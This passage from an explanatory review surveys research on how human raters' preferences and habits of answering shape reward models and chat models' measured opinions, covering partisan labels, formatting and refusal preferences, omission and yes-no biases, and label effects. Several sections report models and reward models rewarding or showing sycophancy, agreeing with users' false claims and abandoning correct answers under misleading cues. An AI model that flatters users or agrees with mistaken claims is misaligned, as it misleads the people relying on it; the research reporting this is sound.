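| Labels used for training | Accuracy on Democrats' labels | Accuracy on independents' labels | Accuracy on Republicans' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' | 57.7% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
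| Independents' | 57.5% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Republicans' | 58.0% | 63.8% | 58.9% |

A classifier trained on Republicans' labels predicted Democrats' labels about as well as one trained on Democrats' labels. Race made more difference than party. Classifiers trained on White raters' labels predicted other White raters' labels with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for those trained on non-White raters' labels.

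This experiment understates how much raters' convictions could matter. Lerner and colleagues trained the classifiers on guesses about what the average American thinks, because too few people had given their own opinions. Democrats and Republicans may make similar guesses about the country even when their own opinions differ. Still, the results show that a statistically significant difference between groups of raters doesn't guarantee that models trained on their labels will differ in the same way.

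### Whose opinions reward models favor

If raters' opinions pass into chat models through a reward model, they should be visible in its scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 of the Pew questions from OpinionQA. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores $r(q,c)$ for question $q$ and option $c$ into probabilities:

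$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options. Elle then compared the probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the same kind of score as Santurkar and colleagues.

The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high in similarity, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low. This profile is almost the reverse of the one reported for OpenAI's tuned models and much closer to that of the base models.

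| Trait | Base models in 2023 | OpenAI's tuned models in 2023 | Elle's reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Low | High | Low |
| Education | Low | High | Low |
| Politics | Moderate | Liberal | Away from the extremes |

The studies tested different models, so the profiles need not agree. OpenAI's reward models may have favored the opinions of liberal graduates even if the open ones did not. But the same reward model could produce both profiles, because the match depends on how concentrated the answers are, as it did with text-davinci-003.

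Suppose a question has four options, and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In group A, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of people choose them, in that order. In group B, the shares are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Elle's conversion gives the probabilities that preference optimization with a $\beta$ of 1 would produce from a starting model with no preference among the options. The second row shows the result with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

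| $\beta$ | Probabilities of the four options | Match with group A | Match with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.975 | 0.742 |
| 0.1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.736 | 0.969 |

With the same reward model scores, the answers are nearly even at the higher $\beta$, like the divided group's, and match the group with a clear favorite at the lower one. If poorer and less educated Americans give more evenly spread answers to the Pew questions, this effect would make reward models look like them and tuned models look like richer graduates. Elle did not test this. She argues that reward models that rank answers the same way would produce the same chat model, but under the formula for preference optimization, the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

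Elle's most useful result for the question of raters is that the seven reward models ranked the demographic groups in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education, so the match with less educated people is less certain than the match with poorer ones.

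The seven reward models learned from several different datasets, and the labels for Starling's reward model came from GPT-4. If each reward model reflected the people who labeled its data, the rankings should have varied more. Their similarity suggests something the models share, such as their pretraining text, or nearly even scores like those in the example. Similar rater pools could also have produced similar rankings, but that would not explain why Starling's reward model fits the pattern.

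Elle also compared the reward models with PRISM participants. How closely they matched depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. The match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. Adding a description of a group to the Pew questions, or an instruction to answer as one of its members, had little effect and usually did not improve the match with that group.

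Chat models from different companies also resemble each other more than people do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, such as expressing an emotion or keeping it in check. Ten people also chose an action in each dilemma. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the test did not measure neutrality.

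When people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its repeated answers on average. Amplification during training could explain this consistency, but average agreement was still above 83% when Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families.

Amplification alone can't explain that second figure. If each company's raters were a separate sample of an evenly divided public, some groups would by chance favor one action and some the other, and amplification would make the models disagree more. The models agree, so the cause must be something the companies share. The companies might hire similar raters, but they also train on much of the same web text, write similar guidelines and sometimes train on answers from one another's models.

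## Which surface features do raters reward?

The groups that raters belong to have had fairly small effects on the models trained on their labels. We can learn more about what raters reward from the replies they choose between. Movva and colleagues looked for features that separate preferred from rejected replies in seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. They converted each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and in each pair subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find 32 recurring differences, about four of which apply to a typical pair. They then had a language model describe each difference in words and used a regression to estimate how much each one changes a reply's chance of being preferred when length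 stays the same.

These few features gave about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. The table shows some of the effects in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' replies. Community Alignment is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. In the Reddit data, upvotes serve as ratings.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Effect on chance of winning |
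|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Uncertainty or deflection instead of an answer | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
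| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters across the datasets favored direct answers and structured formatting, but most of their other preferences varied. Chatbot Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Raters favored flippant jokes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but disfavored them in Anthropic's data.

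Rater groups disagree most sharply about refusals. Anthropic's raters favored refusing violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena voters usually picked the reply that complied, even with toxic requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on only 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, those with the clearest refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Opinion studies often count a refusal as a neutral answer, so a developer's choice of datasets could change how neutral a model appears.

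The result for sustainability probably doesn't reflect a political preference. About three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as center or left-leaning, and the rejected replies brought up the environment where it was irrelevant, such as when a user wanted an outfit for a formal event or help building a website. If a reward model learned from these labels to give environmental concern a low score everywhere, the chat model could become less supportive of environmental policy, even though few raters had opposed it.

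In the Community Alignment dataset, political differences appeared more in raters' reactions to content than to formatting. Raters disagreed about lists more than about any other feature, with an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs. This preference varied significantly with age, education and gender, but the paper doesn't list politics among the significant differences. Political views did affect how raters responded to sustainability and to cultural or spiritual reflections.

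### Summarizing labels as rules

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to turn preference data into readable principles. They had a language model read individual pairs of replies and propose rules that would explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar rules, kept one from each group and tested how often each of these picked the same reply as the rater. The best rules form a short "constitution" that another model can use to reproduce the raters' choices.

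The table gives the share of relevant pairs in which the rater's choice matched the rule. At 50%, a rule does no better than chance.

| Rule: select the reply that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

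Length had a small effect, and vagueness had a large negative one. The last row matters most for opinions because Chatbot Arena voters and PRISM raters would push a model in opposite directions on neutrality. The rule applied to 46% of the PRISM pairs but only 10% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, probably because PRISM's organizers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to explain the votes in 18,319 Chatbot Arena conversations. 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct reasons it gave. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of conversations, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. It cited thoroughness especially often in conversations about politics.

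When 50 people looked at some of these pairs, they chose GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time. But they too were guessing why someone else had voted as they did. A voter may find a reply more thorough because they agree with it, and an observer who doesn't know the voter's politics would notice only the thoroughness. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that several sets of rules may explain the same labels equally well.

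### Confidence and hedging

Raters may also reward a confident tone when the content doesn't justify it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to judge generated text that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive text, and its tone distorted their judgments of how many errors it contained. They also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall preference scores. The researchers found preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness disproportionately.

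In newer results on ordinary requests, raters mark down replies that express uncertainty or deflect the question. PRISM raters, however, disliked both definite opinions and refusals to discuss an opinion, and preferred replies that presented several viewpoints in a neutral tone. Raters can therefore dislike hedging about facts but like balance on disputed subjects. Training on labels like PRISM's could make a chat model more neutral without moving it to the left or right.

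### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the best-known early evidence that preference data rewards agreement. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated each feature's weight with the formula

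$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows feature $i$ more than reply B does, −1 if B shows it more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters reward the feature. This extends the earlier sum of stance and style to 23 terms, but none of the terms represents the rater's own politics.

The formula predicted 71.3% of new labels correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped a reply win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but an effect of that size is enough to matter after strong optimization. If a feature wins 56% of comparisons and half of the starting model's replies have it, its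 share rises to about 92% under the formula for preference optimization with $\beta = 0.1$.

In practice, other features of a reply can outweigh its agreement with the user. When Sharma and colleagues optimized replies against the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates users' valid claims from contested and false ones, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. A language model scored how strongly each reply endorsed the user's claim. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

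| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs tied on agreeableness, including 70% of those in Community Alignment. When one reply was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Agreeableness has a modest effect on average, but a larger one when Chatbot Arena users make moral claims.

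Chatbot Arena users may be rewarding agreement with their own views, since they wrote the claims and then voted on the replies. But Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations, and they showed almost no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, because Chatbot Arena asks people which model they like better, while Community Alignment draws their attention to values.

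A reward for agreement moves replies toward whatever view the user has expressed. It doesn't directly favor either side on a survey question with no information about the user. But if most users who state a political view are liberal, most of the rewarded replies will be liberal, and the model may learn to give liberal answers even to users who haven't stated a view.

### Testing one feature at a time

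In ordinary preference data, features occur together. A long reply may also contain more information, and a technical one may come from a better model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting method. GPT-4o strengthened one feature of a reply and then removed it, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

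Each feature had 100 such pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The judges were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, except for the vagueness pairs, which used technical questions and were judged by three of the researchers. Four reward models then scored the same pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons from several sources.

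The study uses two measures. The *skew* is how often the version with more of the feature wins. The *miscalibration rate* is how often a reward model disagrees with the human majority:

$$\text{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

For pair $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the model scores the altered version higher and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human choice. Both measures are necessary because people and a model could each pick the flattering version half the time but on different pairs.

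| Feature | Skew, people | Skew, reward models | Change in model skew after retraining | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | Well below the models | About 61% | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Below people | −7.9 | +3.8 |

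The first two columns help separate the raters' biases from those of the reward models. People and reward models were equally biased toward lists, so the models could have learned this bias from human labels. However, the instruction the paper gives for removing lists is the one for removing flattery. This is apparently a misprint, and the result about lists depends on its being one.

The reward models favored length, jargon and vagueness much more than people did. Findeis and colleagues found that raters chose the longer reply slightly more often in ordinary pairs. In this study, people chose the longer version only a third of the time, which suggests that they usually like length for the information that comes with it. In a sample of the reward models' training data, labelers chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A model trained on such pairs could learn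 to reward jargon itself, even if the labelers were responding to the expertise that often accompanies it. Part of the gap between the reward models and people could also come from differences between the crowdworkers and the labelers.

Overall, the reward models did not favor sycophancy more than people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on about 41% of these pairs. Commercial chat models used as judges favored it far more, picking the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

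### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply, and kept the original label. They made 500 to 1,000 new pairs this way for each feature. Retraining a reward model on these pairs taught it to score the reply with the added feature, such as extra jargon, below the other reply.

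Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The method has a weakness that isn't visible in the averages. In every new pair, the feature counted as a fault, whether or not people disliked it. This helped with jargon and vagueness, which the models had overrated. But the models had already matched people on lists and rated sycophancy lower than people did, so retraining moved them further from human preferences on both. With 100 pairs per feature, only the reductions in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness were statistically significant.

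Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced all three skews, to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. The experiments didn't test political positions, so they can't show whether removing these biases would change a chat model's opinions.

### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have since changed some of these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of current rankings. Using school mathematics problems, they compared each model's score for an incorrect answer with its score for a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones favored concise answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training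 data to remove the preference for length, but overcorrected. How a reward model scores length therefore depends on its developers' corrections as well as on its raters.

The penalty for hedging remained. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it.

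The reward models also still favored agreeing with mistaken users. The researchers selected questions that each model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. These were questions of fact, so shared values can't explain the agreement.

The researchers tried to correct each bias without retraining the model. They averaged its internal activations for replies with a feature and for replies without it, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of general accuracy. It failed for agreement because reducing the model's support for mistaken users made other results worse, such as its support for users who were right.

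The study also found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 replies, it measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The language models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma also differ in the values they express. Rewarding one family's style could therefore also reinforce some of its opinions, but Fein and colleagues did not test this.

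## Can habits of answering look like changed opinions?

Barmettler's referendum tests suggested that a tendency to say no can look like an opinion. Training can also make a model more likely to stay neutral, advise against acting or follow cues in the prompt. Such habits are the most direct way for style to affect measured opinions, because they can do so even if the training data has no political or moral lean.

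### Saying no to opposite questions

The clearest evidence comes from moral dilemmas. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared chat models with people in three experiments and used a fourth to look for the source of the differences. The first experiment used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

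The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. People also have this *omission bias*, which Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) define in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* as a preference for harm caused by omissions over harm caused by actions. They used 313 participants to replicate a 1991 experiment on the bias.

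In the second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models leaned toward the word "no" and the people didn't, so the models' advice changed when the question was reversed. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Such a model answers no both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

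Reversing a question's wording makes it possible to measure the habit. Suppose a model says yes to "Should I leave?" 35% of the time and to "Should I stay?" 45% of the time. The first question suggests 35% support for leaving, and the second suggests 55%. The average, 45%, is the support for leaving once the habit is removed. The habit lowers the yes rate by ten points on both questions. Without it, the two yes rates would add up to 100%, whatever the model's level of support for leaving.

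The content part still combines two things, a view about helping and a reluctance to act. To separate them, researchers also have to change what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. Helping now means staying put. With both changes there are four questions, and a simple model of the answers is:

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.5 + hH + aA + w$$

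$H$ is 1 if "yes" means helping and −1 if it means not helping. $A$ is 1 if "yes" means acting and −1 if it means doing nothing. The three numbers to estimate are the model's leans toward helping ($h$), acting ($a$) and the word "yes" ($w$). The table shows a made-up model with $h = 0.10$, $a = -0.15$ and $w = -0.10$.

| Situation | Question | Yes answers | Apparent support for helping |
|---|---|---|---|
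| On the call | Do you leave to help? | 35% | 35% |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | 45% | 55% |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the call? | 15% | 85% |
| With the roommate | Do you stay to help? | 65% | 65% |

Support for helping averages 60% over the four questions. A researcher who asked only one of them could report a figure as low as 35% or as high as 85%. The formula is a simplification because it assumes each habit moves every answer by the same amount, which can't hold near 0% or 100%.

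Real models have habits about as strong as the made-up model's, whose gap between "yes" and "no" is 20 percentage points. The third experiment compared four models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, the average gap was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

The models' altruism also depended on whether the altruistic option required action. 404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. A test that used only questions where the altruistic option required no action would make the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

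### Chat tuning as the source

In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur didn't. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning for chat.

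The pretrained model's result is weak evidence by itself, because a base model that barely responds to the questions would show neither bias. Base models can also follow other cues. In the strategic games of *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), the base version of Llama 3 8B mainly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Tuning weakened the model's biases overall but made it respond to which behavior the prompt favored, a cue the base model had ignored.

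Centaur strengthens the conclusion, because it was trained to predict people's real choices in experiments and still lacked the two biases. So further training doesn't create them automatically, and the kind of training matters. For the same reason, it seems unlikely that the chat model got the biases simply by learning what people would do in these dilemmas.

Raters' convictions are a poor explanation for the yes-no bias. The option that "no" supports depends on the question's wording, so a view about roommates or assisted suicide could not produce a bias toward "no". People also tend to have the opposite bias, saying yes whatever the truth is, as Bhatt and Ivanova note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. Chat models, however, learn from many examples of declining a request, and "no" may have become a safe way to begin most answers. The experiment did not test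 this explanation or separate the effects of SFT and preference optimization.

Omission bias is harder to attribute to either rater values or style preferences. Raters have the bias themselves, and preference optimization can turn a mild bias into a strong one. But raters may also want a chatbot to be more cautious than they would be themselves. In that case the training data would contain a preference about how chatbots should advise people, and a dilemma test would record it as a view about the dilemma.

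### Inaction when the default changes

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering no leaves the deer alive in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second.

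A model whose choices depend only on the outcome should therefore give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues count answering no both times as omission bias and answering yes both times as action bias. The table shows seven of their 13 models.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
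| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Gemma-3-12B answered no 77% of the time. A model answering at random with that share of noes would give two noes in 59% of pairs and choose the same outcome in 35%. Gemma chose the same outcome only slightly more often than that, so a single answer is weak evidence of which outcome it favors. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same outcome in 84% of pairs, far more than the roughly 50% expected from random answers with its share of noes. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias.

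The measure still works when the default changes, but it doesn't separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. In the roommate example, this design would use only "Do you leave to help?" and "Do you go to the call?". The made-up model answers "no" to these questions 75% of the time on average, 25 points above an even split. Fifteen of those points come from its bias toward inaction and ten from its bias toward "no". Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two. GPT-4o's low figure is consistent with an earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which reported that GPT-4o was the only model without a bias toward "no".

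The choice of scenarios also raises the figures, because omission bias seems to be strongest on the hardest moral questions. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept the pairs where at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test answered no twice on an average of 30% of these pairs, compared with 12% of a sample of the excluded pairs.

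The instructions given to the models mattered even more. When Lee and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the average fell from 30% to 14%, though part of the drop came from models saying yes twice. The average rose to 40% when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they gave one and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early answer tends to favor inaction and that models then use the later reasoning to justify it. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from tuning.

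### Wording and the middle of the scale

Survey questions raise similar problems. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues changed Pew questions from OpinionQA in ways that affect people's answers, such as reversed wording, and in ways that don't, such as small typos. They made 2,578 pairs of questions and sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models, including three sizes of Llama 2 and their chat versions.

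On 40 pairs of questions with opposite wordings, such as whether voting "can be limited" or "should not be forbidden", the base Llama 2 models tended to say yes to both. Their yes rates for the two wordings added up to between 142% and 160%, depending on model size. "Yes" was also option A, so the models may have preferred either the word or the letter. The chat versions reacted less to these changes in wording.

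Removing such a habit can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a base model's yes rates add up to 150% and its chat version's add up to 100%, while the content part stays the same. Measured support would fall by 25 points on every question where "yes" means support and rise by 25 where "yes" means opposition. If "yes" were the progressive answer to most questions on a survey, the chat model would seem to have moved right.

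Chat models were more sensitive than base models to changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as typos and scrambled letters. In the 29 cases where these changes significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger for the chat version in 23, and 81% larger on average. A chat model's answer may therefore change because of a typo even if it doesn't change in response to a leading question.

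The chat models resist changes in question wording, except when the middle option is removed. Without a middle option, people tend to move to the mild answers on either side, such as "increased somewhat". All three Llama 2 chat models showed a larger effect in this direction than the base models. In the 13-billion-parameter pair, mild answers rose by 21.3 points for the chat model and fell by 3.5 for the base model. Tuning often makes neutral answers more common, and a survey without a middle option can turn that neutrality into mild support or opposition.

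Refusals don't fit naturally on a scale, and researchers treat them differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, followed an earlier study in leaving out answers such as "I cannot choose", although they consider such answers good in principle. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to answer, the researchers sent another prompt telling it to pick an option. If a model supports a proposal 30 times, opposes it 10 times and abstains 60 times, leaving out the abstentions gives 75% support, while forcing a choice could give anything from 30% to 90%.

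### Reacting to option labels

Oh and Demberg re-examined Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). Takemoto asked models to choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail, labelling the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2". The models' preferences broadly resembled people's, for example in saving humans over pets, though Llama 2's differed in several ways.

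Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with 50,000 scenarios. About 80% of its answers named one of the two cases. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" and left the scenarios unchanged. The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed. When they swapped the original labels between the two scenarios, the model strongly preferred whichever one was called "Case 1".

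A tendency to pick one label can look like a moral preference because the original scenarios did not distribute people evenly between the labels. Suppose choosing (B) spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios. A model that always picks (B) then spares the young 60% of the time, even if age has no effect on its choice. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several traits. These models could read the scenarios, since they did well on cases with an obviously right answer, but they had no stable answers to the dilemmas.

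Balancing can't recover a model's view, though, if the model's preference for a particular label overrides it. As with the Political Compass, a model that always picks the same label scores as exactly neutral, even if it would give a clear answer in free text.

### Following a cue in the prompt

Models may also base their answers on a remark that accompanies the question. Tuning made the models Yang and colleagues tested agree more with users' stated opinions, but a remark can change an answer even if it doesn't come from the user. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) placed a note above each question saying, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority had chosen one of the two options. Across nine models, the strongest notes changed 37% of the moral answers that had disagreed with them.

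Kim and Flanigan also compared notes that favored the benchmark's answer with notes that opposed it:

| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

They call the moral result directional blindness, because the models followed good and bad advice equally often. But before the models saw any note, they agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is no better than guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it will abandon answers scored as right as often as those scored as wrong, even if it weighs each note carefully by its own standards. The equal rates show that the models didn't move toward the benchmark's morality, but they don't show that the models can't judge moral advice.

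The size of the effect still matters for opinion research. GPT-4o changed about 14% of its moral answers and GPT-4o-mini about 65%. Asking for brief reasoning first raised the average share of changed answers from 37% to 51%, while telling the models to judge independently lowered it to about 17%. Reasoning made answers more consistent in the deer test but less consistent here, so it doesn't reliably correct habits of answering. The study did not include base versions, and a note in the prompt is a milder test than a user who argues back over several turns.

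### When a lean toward inaction is a moral position

Some of what these tests measure remains after the corrections. In the deer test, the larger models usually favored the same outcome however the question was worded, and that consistent part of their answers is an opinion in the survey sense. A tendency to favor inaction can also persist when the wording changes, and it is less clear that researchers should correct for it.

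The yes-no bias can't be a moral position. A person on a call must either leave or stay, so advice against both is contradictory. But someone can consistently decline to have the deer killed and also decline to stop the friend, if they think that doing harm is worse than allowing it or that a friend's decision deserves respect. This person counts as biased in the test only on the assumption that outcomes are all that matter. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

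If a model held a principle about doing harm, its preference for inaction should be strongest when acting means harming someone or breaking a promise, and weak when acting is harmless. Dolan reports that the models in Cheung and colleagues' study preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, which counts against such a principle. A general caution about advising people to change things would fit this result better, and would also fit the finding that models favor inaction more when moral theories disagree.

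Such caution may be reasonable for an adviser who knows little about the situation, and a developer or rater could want it for that reason. But a considered policy should be fairly stable, and average omission bias in the deer test ranged from 14% to 57% depending on how the prompt asked the models to reason. At least for the smaller models, much of the bias looks more like a habit of answering than a settled view.

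## Do opinions come along with a rewarded personality?

According to the *bundling hypothesis*, raters' style preferences could also change a model's opinions indirectly. People with different traits tend to hold different opinions, so a base model that predicts pretraining text well has to learn which opinions tend to go with which manner. If training then rewards a warm manner, the model will write more like warm people, and it may take on their opinions too, though no rater chose them.

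Treating the base model as a mixture of writers shows how this could work:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, P(y \mid x, k)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of writers of kind $k$ in the mixture, and $P(y \mid x, k)$ is the chance that such a writer answers question $x$ with $y$. Rewarding a reply multiplies each weight by the chance that this kind of writer would have produced that reply, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

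Suppose a model gives equal weight to warm and cool writers, and 60% of the warm writers support immigration, compared with 40% of the cool ones. Half of the model's answers then support immigration. A developer rewards a warm reply to a question about baking bread, which a warm writer is four times as likely as a cool one to produce. This raises the weight on warm writers to 80%, and rewarding a second such reply raises it to 94%. Support for immigration is now 59%, although the training never mentioned immigration. More rewards of this kind can't raise it above 60%, the level among warm writers.

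Unlike the simple reward for warmth described earlier, bundling could also change which option letter a model picks in a survey.

### The persona selection model

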